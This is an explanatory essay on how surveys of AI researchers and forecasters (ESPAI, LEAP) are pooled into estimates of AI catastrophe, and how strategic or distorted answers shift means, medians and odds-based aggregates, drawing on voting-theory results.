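# How strategically reported probabilities distort pooled estimates of AI catastrophe

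## Where pooled estimates of AI catastrophe come from

A pooled estimate of AI catastrophe combines many people's answers into a single probability that AI will cause human extinction or a disaster of comparable size. The main sources are surveys of researchers who publish on AI and standing panels of experts and experienced forecasters.

Each answer in the pool is a subjective probability, a number between 0% and 100% that expresses how strongly one person expects an event. Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire from counts of past fires, but no such counts exist for AI catastrophes, so two well-informed researchers can answer 1% and 40% without either making an arithmetic error. A respondent's honest belief is the probability they would give if they cared only about accuracy, and the number they report may differ from it.

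### Scored and unscored questions

A meteorologist who forecasts rain every day builds up a record that anyone can check against the rain gauge. An employer or a tournament organiser can use that record to pay for accuracy. They can set the payment by a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting their honest belief.

The standard example is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It penalizes a forecaster by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% and reports that figure receives a penalty of 0.81 if the event occurs and 0.01 if it does not.

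- If she states 10%, her penalty is 0.81 when the event happens and 0.01 when it doesn't. Weighting these by her own belief, she expects 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.
- If she states 30%, she expects 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.13.
- If she states 2%, she expects about 0.096.

If a forecaster believes the probability is *b* and states *r*, her expected penalty is *b*(1 − *b*) + (*r* − *b*)². Her statement affects only the second term, which is zero only when *r* equals *b*, so stating a higher or lower probability than she believes increases her expected penalty. This result depends on squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, a forecaster who believes 10% would minimize her expected penalty by stating 0%.

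An unscored question is one whose outcome will never come, or will come too late to reward or penalise the forecaster. Human extinction is about as clear an example as exists. If it happens, nobody will be left to pay or collect on a bet. If it doesn't, a question about "future AI advances" with no end date never closes, and a question about the next hundred years closes after nearly all the respondents have died.

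Paying forecasters only in the futures where somebody survives to pay them would make things worse. In those futures the Brier penalty for stating *r* is *r*², which is smallest at 0%, so the scheme would reward everyone for denying the risk. A dated question also yields only one outcome. If the century passes without a catastrophe, a forecaster who said 5% gets a penalty of 0.0025 and one who said 15% gets 0.0225, but an observer learns very little from those penalties about which of them judged the risk better.

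### Four ways to make one number out of many

Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. Analysts have several ways to pool them.

- The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by the number of answers: 88 / 5 = 17.6%.
- The median is the middle answer once they stand in order: 5%.
- A trimmed mean is the average left after dropping a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers. Dropping a fifth at each end removes the 1% and the 60%, and the other three average 9%.
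- The geometric mean of odds works on odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The five answers become odds of 1/99, 2/98, 5/95, 20/80 and 60/40. Their natural logarithms are −4.60, −3.89, −2.94, −1.39 and 0.41, which average −2.48. Undoing the logarithm gives odds of about 0.084, and converting back gives a probability of 7.7%.

The same five people can therefore yield a headline estimate of 5% or nearly 18%, depending on the pooling rule. The person who said 60% contributes 12 of the mean's 17.6 percentage points. A false answer can also move the result much further under some rules than others.

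Answers of exactly 0% or 100% are a problem for the geometric mean of odds because their log odds are not finite. An analyst has to replace them with values such as 0.1% or 99.9%, and the choice affects the result. Zeros are common in this field. In the 2023 survey described below, 36% of respondents gave a 0% chance to an extremely good outcome from AI, an extremely bad one, or both.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

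The longest-running source of these numbers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a Berkeley research project led by Katja Grace, has run it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. The team invited around 20,000 researchers who had published in the previous year at any of six leading venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR), and 2,778 responded, for a reported response rate of 15%.

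Grace explains the design in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that strong views about extinction would have little effect on who opened it. Respondents received about $50 each, regardless of the probabilities they reported. The payment was meant to raise the response rate.

The team also randomly assigned each respondent one of three wordings of a question about extinction. About half saw the general wording, and about a quarter saw each of the other two. Because assignment was random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. Nearly everyone also answered a question on how good or bad "high-level machine intelligence" would be for humanity in the long run. Grace and her colleagues define this as unaided machines doing every task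 better and more cheaply than human workers, and they told respondents to assume it will exist at some point. Respondents divided 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

These were the answers in 2023:

| Question | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 points | 5% |
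| Loss of control: human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 19.4% | 26 points | 10% |
| Hundred-year: the general wording, limited to the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 5% |
| Long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence is extremely bad | 2,704 | 9.0% | – | 5% |

In all three extinction wordings, the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers scatter around the mean, is larger than the mean itself. The mean for the general wording is three times the median because most respondents gave low numbers and a minority gave very high ones. Depending on the wording, 41% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

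Grace and colleagues call the answers to the extinction questions mostly consistent. That is fair for the medians, but the means are harder to reconcile. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the loss-of-control mean should not exceed the general one. But it is 3.2 points higher, which works out to about 2.7 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce. The 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction.

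The effect appears to be larger in the question on long-run impact. Its "extremely bad" category is at least as broad as extinction, and respondents were told to assume that the technology arrives, yet the mean was 9%, little more than half the mean from the general wording. Respondents had to divide 100% among several outcomes, which may well have lowered the high answers. Whatever the cause, ordinary features of a questionnaire can shift a mean by several points even when nobody misreports, and any attempt to detect deliberate misreporting has to account for such shifts.

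A response rate of 15% leaves room for selection bias, the distortion that arises when people with certain views are more likely to answer. AI Impacts concedes that researchers who work on AI safety probably respond more often, but argues that they are few. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. This is a good defence of the median but a weaker one of the mean, because if a tenth of the sample answered 60%, they alone would contribute 6 percentage points to the mean.

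### The fourth survey

AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, so the 2023 figures are no longer the newest in the series. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' results page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has the same final count.

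Portfolio gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the general wording. Across all three wordings (1,489 answers), the mean was 18.2%, with 51% of respondents answering 10% or higher and 26% answering 25% or higher. A Czech press account, smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives matching figures. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% from a December 2024 survey that is almost certainly this one.

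The median therefore doubled between the two rounds, while the mean rose by about two points. The doubling probably overstates the change in opinion. People tend to give round numbers, and when many answers are exactly 5% or exactly 10%, a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. In the second round, 51% of answers were 10% or higher, so the median only just reached 10%.

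A pooled estimate also depends on who is in the pool. Portfolio reports the survey team's caution that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the survey gets its names. The answers were also more than 18 months old at publication.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute also organized the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another. LEAP's ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results.

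The institute asked about a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. It asked for separate answers under different scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of the AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
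|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100, the median expert said 15% in the rapid scenario.

These figures and ESPAI's medians of 5% and 10% are for different events, so their similarity doesn't show that the two sources agree. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, could meet the LEAP definition but fall far short of extinction, with over seven billion people still alive. ESPAI's wording also includes permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. The LEAP figures depend on a scenario, so anyone who wants one overall number from them must first estimate how likely rapid progress is.

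The LEAP wave includes questions about both the next few years and 2100. The median expert put a 50% chance on the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union restricting the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Anyone will be able to check that forecast in a few years, so a forecaster who cares about their reputation has some reason to answer carefully. The same experts made the forecasts for 2100, and almost none of them will live to see whether those were right.

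Many respondents have a stake in how readers interpret the numbers. According to Portfolio, 34% of respondents to the fourth ESPAI said that faster global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and another 34% said slower progress would. More than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, as Sandle (2026) reported that November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. A researcher who wants a slowdown could state a higher probability than they believe, one who wants acceleration could state a lower one, and no outcome would reveal that either had misreported. Most respondents may still have given their real beliefs, but the calculation that turns 1,321 answers into "16.2%" or "5%" is the same whether or not the answers are honest.

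## Strategic reports and the other reasons an answer can differ from a belief

Suppose a researcher believes there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction. She enters 20% in a survey because she expects legislators to read the results and wants them to act. Her answer is a strategic report, which has three conditions:

1. The respondent has an honest belief. Hers is 5%.
2. The respondent knows that the stated number differs from that belief.
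3. The respondent states that number in order to influence an audience or the pooled estimate.

A colleague who believes 20% but enters 5% to calm the same legislators also meets all three, though he has deflated his answer rather than inflating it as she did.

Many other answers depart from a belief, or only seem to, without meeting every condition.

| Kind of answer | Is there an honest belief? | Does the number knowingly differ from it? | Is the aim to influence? |
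|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expressive report | Usually | Usually | Not necessarily |
| Motivated but sincere belief | Yes | No | No |
| Rounding | Yes | Slightly | No |
| Response-format effect | Yes, but it changes with the format | No | No |
| Different definition of "doom" | Yes | No | No |
| Refusal to answer | Often | There is no number | Sometimes |

One way to separate these cases is to imagine that every respondent expects a large reward for accuracy and trusts the organiser to pay it. The researcher would then answer 5%, as would someone who had exaggerated only to show which side he was on. But someone who had talked himself into believing 20% would still answer 20%, as would someone who thought the question was about a broader disaster.

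### A change of format worth nearly six orders of magnitude

The way a survey asks its question can change answers much more than a typical lie would. The researcher above reported four times the probability she believed. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, and his colleagues reported in 2023 that a different prompt had lowered the public's answers by a factor of several hundred thousand.

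*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) describes how Karger's team asked several hundred members of the public the same extinction questions it had put to experts and superforecasters. The median answer was 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. The team then returned to the same people with eight or ten examples of rare events and their known probabilities. According to AI Impacts, these included a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and respondents now had to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and to 1 in 30 million for AI, which is a drop by a factor of 600,000 for AI.

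Nobody in this group had an evident reason to lie in one format but not the other. Karger's explanation is that most people have little intuition for the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000 because they rarely deal with such unlikely events.

The team had changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. A follow-up suggests that the examples had at least some effect. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. Karger acknowledges that these respondents may have been badly calibrated or may only have meant that the risk was very low. If they only meant that the risk was very low, they were ranking AI extinction below everything else on the list, and the researchers recorded that ranking as a probability.

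Examples can also improve an answer. In the same interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, and Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. Nobody can look up a true figure for extinction, so the experiment doesn't show whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is the better estimate, or even which of them the respondents "really" believed.

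This matters for ESPAI only if AI researchers react as the public did. AI Impacts doubts that they do, arguing that someone who believed 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1% and would be unlikely to enter 5%. Karger's results weaken that argument, since a group whose median was 5% for extinction from any cause later answered 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts' better argument is that researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had thought about them less. If long reflection tended to lead people to tiny probabilities, the researchers who had thought more should have given lower ones, although people who consider the risk tiny may be the ones who stop thinking about it.

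In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more practised with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. A fall of four orders of magnitude, for example, would turn 5% into 1 in 200,000. As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the second prompt on either group.

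### Rounding, definitions and sincere bias

Rounding is a milder version of the same problem. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments on such risks need response options fine enough to record very small probabilities. Without them, a person who believes 0.001% may report 1%.

AI Impacts suspects that many of its 0% and 1% answers stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but thinks this doesn't matter for the median and barely matters for the mean. That's correct, but it matters much more for the geometric mean of odds. Take the earlier answers of 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, and suppose that the person who said 1% really believed 0.001%. Correcting that answer leaves the median at 5% and moves the arithmetic mean only from 17.6% to 17.4%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 7.7% to 2.1%.

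Honest people can seem dishonest when they answer questions that define AI catastrophe differently. Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris a project in which 22 people debated AI risk at length. The concerned group put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. When asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next 1,000 years, which included cases where AI kills at least half of humanity and leaves human wellbeing much lower, the concerned group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Someone who heard a sceptic say 0.1% in one interview and 30% in another might suspect dishonesty if they didn't know the questions were different.

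Public figures often give probabilities without clearly defining the event. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for several routes to catastrophe, from people misusing AI to systems escaping control. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. These numbers refer to different events, so their average would not estimate the probability of either one.

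The same person can be on record with two different estimates. Axios reports that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. A campaign page, If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, quotes him in 2024 as putting the existential threat above 50%. "Existential threat" can cover more than extinction. People also often reach one figure by their own reasoning and a more moderate one after allowing for the views of well-informed people who disagree. Someone who cared only about accuracy would normally report the more moderate figure, so we can't assume that the higher number is Hinton's real belief and that he played down the lower one.

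A sincere belief can be biased. An engineer with shares in an AI company may find reassuring arguments more convincing than he should, and a safety researcher who has spent ten years on the danger may do the same with alarming ones. Both are reporting what they believe, so their answers don't belong in the contamination share, which counts only answers that are not honest beliefs. Their answers can still distort a pooled estimate, and promising secrecy or paying for honesty would not remove the bias.

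Expressive reports are harder to identify. Karger told Rodriguez about an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. In his paraphrase, she said that she had to be an optimist about AI extinction and would hedge towards lower risk, and then put the chance at perhaps 15%. Her answer was expressive if she chose a number that sounded low to her in order to convey optimism, but honest if she believed 15% and considered that a small risk. In the latter case, people who find the figure alarming disagree with her only about what counts as small.

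Forecasters can also knowingly misreport to improve their scores. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, relays a comment about Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts and receive scores. The commenter said that some forecasters had joked about giving extinction a low probability, since they won't receive a score if everyone is dead. Anyone who did this in earnest would meet the first two conditions but not the third, because they wouldn't be aiming at an audience.

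People who refuse to answer a survey can still shift its result. Some researchers turn down surveys such as ESPAI because they dislike how others use the results. If the people who would have said 1% and 2% in the five-person example stay away, the median rises from 5% to 20%, even though every remaining answer is honest.

### Motives in both directions

Anyone who wants governments to act quickly on AI has a reason to report a higher probability of catastrophe than they believe. A legislator can dismiss 1% more easily than 20%, and an organisation that raises money to reduce a risk looks more useful when the risk looks larger. Politicians do hear high estimates. Axios reported that, as the public argument over extinction odds spread in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, was convening a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

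People who already think the risk is high are more likely to choose a career in reducing it, so safety researchers would tend to give high estimates even if all of them were honest. Critics sometimes say that these researchers exaggerate because their jobs depend on the danger. That argument is weak on its own, because one could equally say that AI developers understate the risk, since they profit when customers and regulators believe that their products are safe.

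Commercial interest can push the same company to overstate or understate the risk. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" weeks before a planned share offering that could value his employer, Anthropic, at $2 trillion. According to Axios, many people took the post for either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. If it was a blunder, he stated an honest belief that hurt Anthropic. If it was marketing, he made the company's technology sound more powerful to investors. Axios adds that Hinton, Musk and Amodei had voiced similar fears before, some of them for years. That counts against the idea that anyone invented the claim for the share offering, though it can't rule out an older commercial motive.

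The motives for understating a probability get less attention. In 2021, people who work on AI risk discussed them on an online forum, after a survey of 44 researchers in the field returned higher estimates than many had expected from earlier public statements. One participant argued that scientists sound sober when they call a danger unlikely but worth attention, and like doomsday prophets when they call it likely. He thought similar pressure had led institutions to understate the danger of COVID-19 in early 2020. He also listed the fear that a panic would bring badly designed regulation or even encourage countries and companies to race. Some people might worry less about causing a panic than about being accused of it.

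Another participant had noticed that he gave lower probabilities than usual for transformative AI within ten years when he talked to people who he thought would be put off by high numbers. He hadn't done this on purpose, so his answers fail the second condition, at least until he noticed. In an anonymous survey he felt uneasy about his real figures but gave them anyway.

His experience fits the idea that people understate more when others can see their names, but the surveys offer only weak support for it. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* gives the 2021 survey's median as 30% for catastrophe from AI systems that fail to do what their deployers intended. Another anonymous survey, which drew on several of the same organisations, found a median of 10% for a broader category of AI catastrophe. Both surveys were anonymous, so fear of being identified can't explain the gap, but they differed in wording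 and in who replied.

The economist Timur Kuran gives a more general account of this kind of pressure in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure, and knowledge falsification for misrepresenting what one believes for the same reason. Misstating a probability under such pressure is closer to knowledge falsification. In Kuran's account, the social penalty for speaking honestly depends on how many others already do, so one person becoming slightly more willing to speak can change what a whole group says.

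Suppose ten researchers all privately put the probability of AI catastrophe at 30% but say 5% in public unless enough colleagues have spoken honestly. One will speak honestly regardless, another needs one honest colleague, another needs two, and so on up to nine. Each person who speaks brings in the next, and the public average reaches 30%. If the researcher who needed one honest colleague needs two instead, the process stops after one speaker and the public average is 7.5%, although all ten still believe 30%. Stated estimates could jump from one year to the next without anyone's belief about the risk changing.

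Someone who says 5% to protect their standing is reporting strategically, because they are trying to influence what colleagues think of them. Anonymity removes most of that motive, since nobody can connect the number to a name. But it doesn't deter a respondent who wants to move the pooled figure, and may even make them bolder.

### Hard cases

Suppose an advocate thinks the chance of catastrophe is between 5% and 20%, and would say 10% if she had to give one number and cared only about accuracy. If she tells a reporter that the risk "could be as high as 20%", she has stated her belief accurately, even if the reporter remembers only the 20%. If she enters 20% in a survey as her estimate in order to raise the average, she meets all three conditions. Survey results can also be quoted selectively. PauseAI lists the averages from the 2023 ESPAI and leaves out the much lower medians, although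 it does include a median for the 2022 round. The averages are correct, and citing them doesn't misreport anyone's belief, whatever impression they leave.

A researcher might believe the probability of catastrophe is 3% but enter 0% because he objects to the question. Such objections are common. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes critics who say that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The researcher's answer meets the first two conditions for a strategic report, and it meets the third if he wants to lower the average. If he only wants to register his irritation, the answer is expressive, though it lowers the average by the same amount.

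Clear instructions at least make it easier to tell a protest answer from a rounded one. Respondents to the survey in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) read that 0% means certainty that an event will never occur. Someone who believes the probability is 3% but enters 0% after reading that can't plausibly claim to have rounded.

An AI executive says "10 to 25%" on a podcast. He probably has some honest belief, but outsiders can't check whether his range contains it. He certainly hopes to influence his listeners, as executives usually do in public, but that is weak evidence of a misreport because people also try to persuade with numbers they believe. His answer is also vague unless he says what would count as a catastrophe and by when. Without those details, an analyst who enters the midpoint of 17.5% in a dataset has made up most of its precision.

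The last case is a person who has never formed a view and says 30% because it will get attention. The third condition clearly holds. The second seems to fail, because he has no belief for the 30% to differ from. One could define his honest belief as the number he would give if only accuracy mattered, since he would surely give some number if paid enough to think about it. For someone with no settled view, though, that definition may yield a range several orders of magnitude wide. Karger's public respondents gave 2% under one prompt and 1 in 30 million under another, and it isn't obvious that either prompt revealed their true belief.

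A workable rule is to call his answer a misreport if it falls outside the range of answers he would give under reasonable prompts when trying to be accurate. By that rule, 30% is a misreport if his careful answers would run from 1 in 30 million to 5%, but not if they might reach 40%. Even in the second case, his 30% belongs in the contamination share because he chose it for its effect, though an analyst who discovered this would have no true figure to replace it with.

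## When exaggeration pays

The best number for a respondent who is willing to misreport depends on how the organiser will combine the answers and on what everyone else says, so economists analyse the problem as a game. Assume that each respondent has a target, the published figure she would most like to see, and that she likes the result better the closer it comes to that target from either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Her target may be her honest belief, if she only wants the public to share it. But a campaigner who believes the probability is 5% may want newspapers to print 40%.

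### Why the mean rewards extreme answers

Suppose five respondents have targets of 2%, 5%, 5%, 30% and 60%, and the organiser will publish the mean. If they all report their targets, the mean is 20.4%.

The respondent who wants 60% finds that far too low. She would have to answer 258% to raise the mean to 60% by herself, so she answers 100%, the maximum, and the mean rises to 28.4%. The three respondents with low targets now find the mean much too high, so they all switch to 0%, which lowers it to 26%. The respondent who wants 30% can then bring the mean to exactly 30% by answering 50%.

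| Target | Honest answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Mean | 20.4% | 30% |

At this point the answers form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can bring the mean closer to their own target by changing their answer alone. The published figure is almost ten points higher than it would be if everyone had answered honestly, and none of the five has stated their target.

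*Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) shows that this pattern is general. Renault and Trannoy were studying public budgets, such as tax systems that let each household choose which school board receives its money. They prove that with single-peaked preferences, the game has exactly one equilibrium result. Everyone whose target is above that result gives the highest possible answer, and everyone whose target is below it gives the lowest. Only someone whose target equals the result may answer anything in between.

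A respondent's best answer is *nb* − *S*, where *n* is the number of respondents, *b* is her target for the average and *S* is the sum of the other answers. If that falls outside the scale, she should state the nearest end of the scale. For the respondent who wants 30%, the best answer is 5 × 30 − 100 = 50. Renault and Trannoy also found that the final average is the median of the *n* targets and *n* − 1 evenly spaced numbers. With five respondents, the evenly spaced numbers are 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the median of all nine numbers is 30.

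Renault and Trannoy (2011) explain in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* that, in a large group, people who want to raise the mean answer 100% and those who want to lower it answer 0%, so the mean settles where it equals the share of people who want it higher. They add that this holds even if participants don't know one another's targets, which survey respondents rarely do.

In the fourth round of AI Impacts' survey, 26% of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 25% or more. If each respondent's answer were the mean they wanted the survey to produce, and all of them had answered strategically to get it, the equilibrium mean would have been between 25% and 26%, compared with an actual mean of 18.2%. About a quarter of the respondents would have answered 100% and nearly all the rest 0%.

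Real answers don't fit this pattern. If everyone who saw the general wording in 2023 had answered either 0% or 100%, the mean of 16.2% would have come with a median of 0% and a standard deviation of about 37 points. The actual median was 5%, and the standard deviation was 23 points. Most respondents can't have been following the equilibrium strategy, although some may have exaggerated more mildly.

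In theory, inflation also has more scope than deflation when the honest numbers are low. Renault and Trannoy show that if the targets in a large group average *m*, the strategic mean must lie between 1 − √(1 − *m*) and √*m*. For targets that average 16.2%, the range is 8.5% to 40.2%, so strategic answers could lower the mean by at most about 8 points but raise it by as much as 24. A respondent with a target of 5% who wants a lower mean can drop only five points, while one with a target of 30% who wants a higher mean can add seventy. Respondents who want a lower estimate have far more room when answers are pooled by the geometric mean of odds.

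Trimming the extremes doesn't necessarily help. If the organiser drops the highest and lowest of the five answers, honest reporting gives an average of 13.3%. But suppose the respondent who wants 60% answers 100%, the one who wants 30% answers 90%, and the other three answer 0%. Trimming removes the 100% and one of the zeros, and the remaining answers average 30%. Again, no respondent can bring the average closer to the figure they want by changing only their own answer.

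### What the median prevents

If the organiser publishes the median, honest answers from the same five people give 5%, and none of them can gain by lying. The respondent who wants 60% could say 100%, but the median would stay at 5% because her answer was already above it. The respondent who wants 2% could say 0%, which would also leave the median at 5%, while saying 10% would raise it to 10%, further from her target. The two who want 5% already have the result they want.

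A rule is strategy-proof if no respondent can get a result she prefers by stating anything other than her target. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which rules are strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked. He considered rules that use only the stated targets, treat all respondents alike and never choose a result when another would suit somebody better and nobody worse. Every strategy-proof rule of this kind takes the median of the *n* stated targets and *n* − 1 other numbers fixed in advance by the organiser. Economists call these fixed numbers phantom voters (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021, *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*).

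With five respondents, two phantoms at 0% and two at 100% cancel out, which leaves the ordinary median. Placing the phantoms at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% instead gives 30%, the same figure that strategic respondents produce under the mean. An organiser who wanted that figure could therefore get it from honest answers.

However, the theorem applies to respondents' targets, which can be very different from their beliefs. Suppose one of the two respondents at 5% still believes 5% but wants the published figure to be as high as possible. Her target is now 100%, so she has an incentive to report that. The answers become 2%, 5%, 30%, 60% and 100%, and the median jumps from 5% to 30%. That is more than the mean, which rises 19 points, from 20.4% to 39.4%. In a large survey with hundreds of answers at exactly 5%, one such switch would usually leave the median unchanged.

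The median's protection against exaggeration also weakens if readers see other statistics. AI Impacts publishes medians, means and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more. A respondent who believes the probability is 8% can raise that share by answering 10%. One who believes it is 30% and wants to cause alarm can't move the median by answering 100%, but she can raise the mean, which a journalist may quote instead.

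Collusion is less of a threat than one might expect, because people who want a higher median are normally above it already. If the respondents who want 30% and 60% agreed to answer 100% together, the median would still be 5%. To raise it, they would have to pay or persuade someone below the median to answer above it, or bring in new respondents. Adding two recruits who both answered 100% to the original five respondents would raise the median to 30%. AI Impacts chooses whom to invite, which makes recruitment hard, but a group could still urge its invited members to reply.

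Even without collusion, all five respondents could answer 90% although each would prefer a lower median. This is also an equilibrium, because the median would be 90% and no one could change it alone. There's little reason to expect this in practice, but it means that under a median, people gain nothing by answering honestly when their answers don't affect the result.

### How people behave when they could gain by lying

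Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, tested both rules on 120 participants at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Groups of five divided a budget among three projects. Each participant had a preferred split and earned more money the closer the group's result came to it.

Under the mean, only about 6% of proposals were honest. When participants knew only their own preferred split, they quickly learned to misreport it, and the honest share fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. Still, only about 36% of proposals matched the equilibrium that the researchers considered easiest to find, though nearly half were at least close to it.

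The researchers had to adapt the median for three projects because three separate medians may not add up to the budget. Their version was not fully strategy-proof, but honesty was an equilibrium in half of the situations they tested. Even so, only 19% of proposals were honest. Participants whose preferred split was in a pivotal position were honest 30% of the time, compared with 16% for the others. Many of the others lost nothing by misreporting, and some wrote afterwards that they had tried to irritate their fellow participants.

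A participant who proposes spending the whole budget on one project is bargaining, and hasn't said anything false. But a researcher who believes the probability is 5% and tells a survey that her estimate is 20% has said something false, and she may be reluctant to do that.

The evidence from less artificial settings is more reassuring. In *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, Puppe and Rollmann (2022) invited 510 students, in groups of 17, to divide €100 between a campus bike workshop and a campus garden. The voters earned nothing from the result. The researchers concluded that strategic voting was much less common than laboratory experiments would suggest. Contrary to the standard theory, committee members in Le Quement and Marcin's (2017) *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* also lied little when they exchanged unverifiable messages before a vote, even though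 everyone knew that their interests differed.

Researchers disagree about how to read the first experiment on mean voting, which Marchese and Montefiori reported in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (2011). Renault and Trannoy cite it as evidence that voters did not strongly misrepresent their preferences, since the results fell between the predictions for honest and strategic voting. Puppe and Rollmann say it fits their own finding of extreme votes.

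An AI survey probably resembles the campus vote more than the laboratory, because respondents answer once, usually without feedback, and no money depends on the result.

### Audiences that expect exaggeration

So far, the respondents have treated the published figure as if readers would take it at face value, but readers who suspect exaggeration will discount it.

Suppose half of a group of researchers report honestly and half multiply their beliefs by four. Each of them believes either 5% or 20%, with equal probability. A legislator knows all this but can't tell who is who. When he hears 20%, it could come from an honest researcher who believes 20% or an exaggerator who believes 5%, so he should treat it as 12.5%. His concern is then 7.5 points higher than if the exaggerator had been believed to be at 5%, and 7.5 points lower than the honest researcher's report warrants. His estimates are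 still right on average, but he can't tell from a report of 20% which of the two beliefs the researcher holds.

The honest researcher could restore the right impression by saying 80%, since the legislator would then infer a belief of 20%. Exaggeration by some people thus pressures others to exaggerate just to be understood. People were similarly suspicious of Evan Hubinger's warning that AI could kill everyone. Legislators may discount reassurance too. If they assume that AI executives play down the danger, an executive who honestly believes the risk is 2% will struggle to convince them.

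Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that people can send without penalty and nobody can verify. The standard model comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An informed sender advises a receiver, who then acts. The sender wants a somewhat stronger action than the receiver would choose with the same information, so a precise number from her isn't credible. She would inflate it if he took it literally, and inflate it further if he subtracted the usual amount. She can credibly communicate only broad categories.

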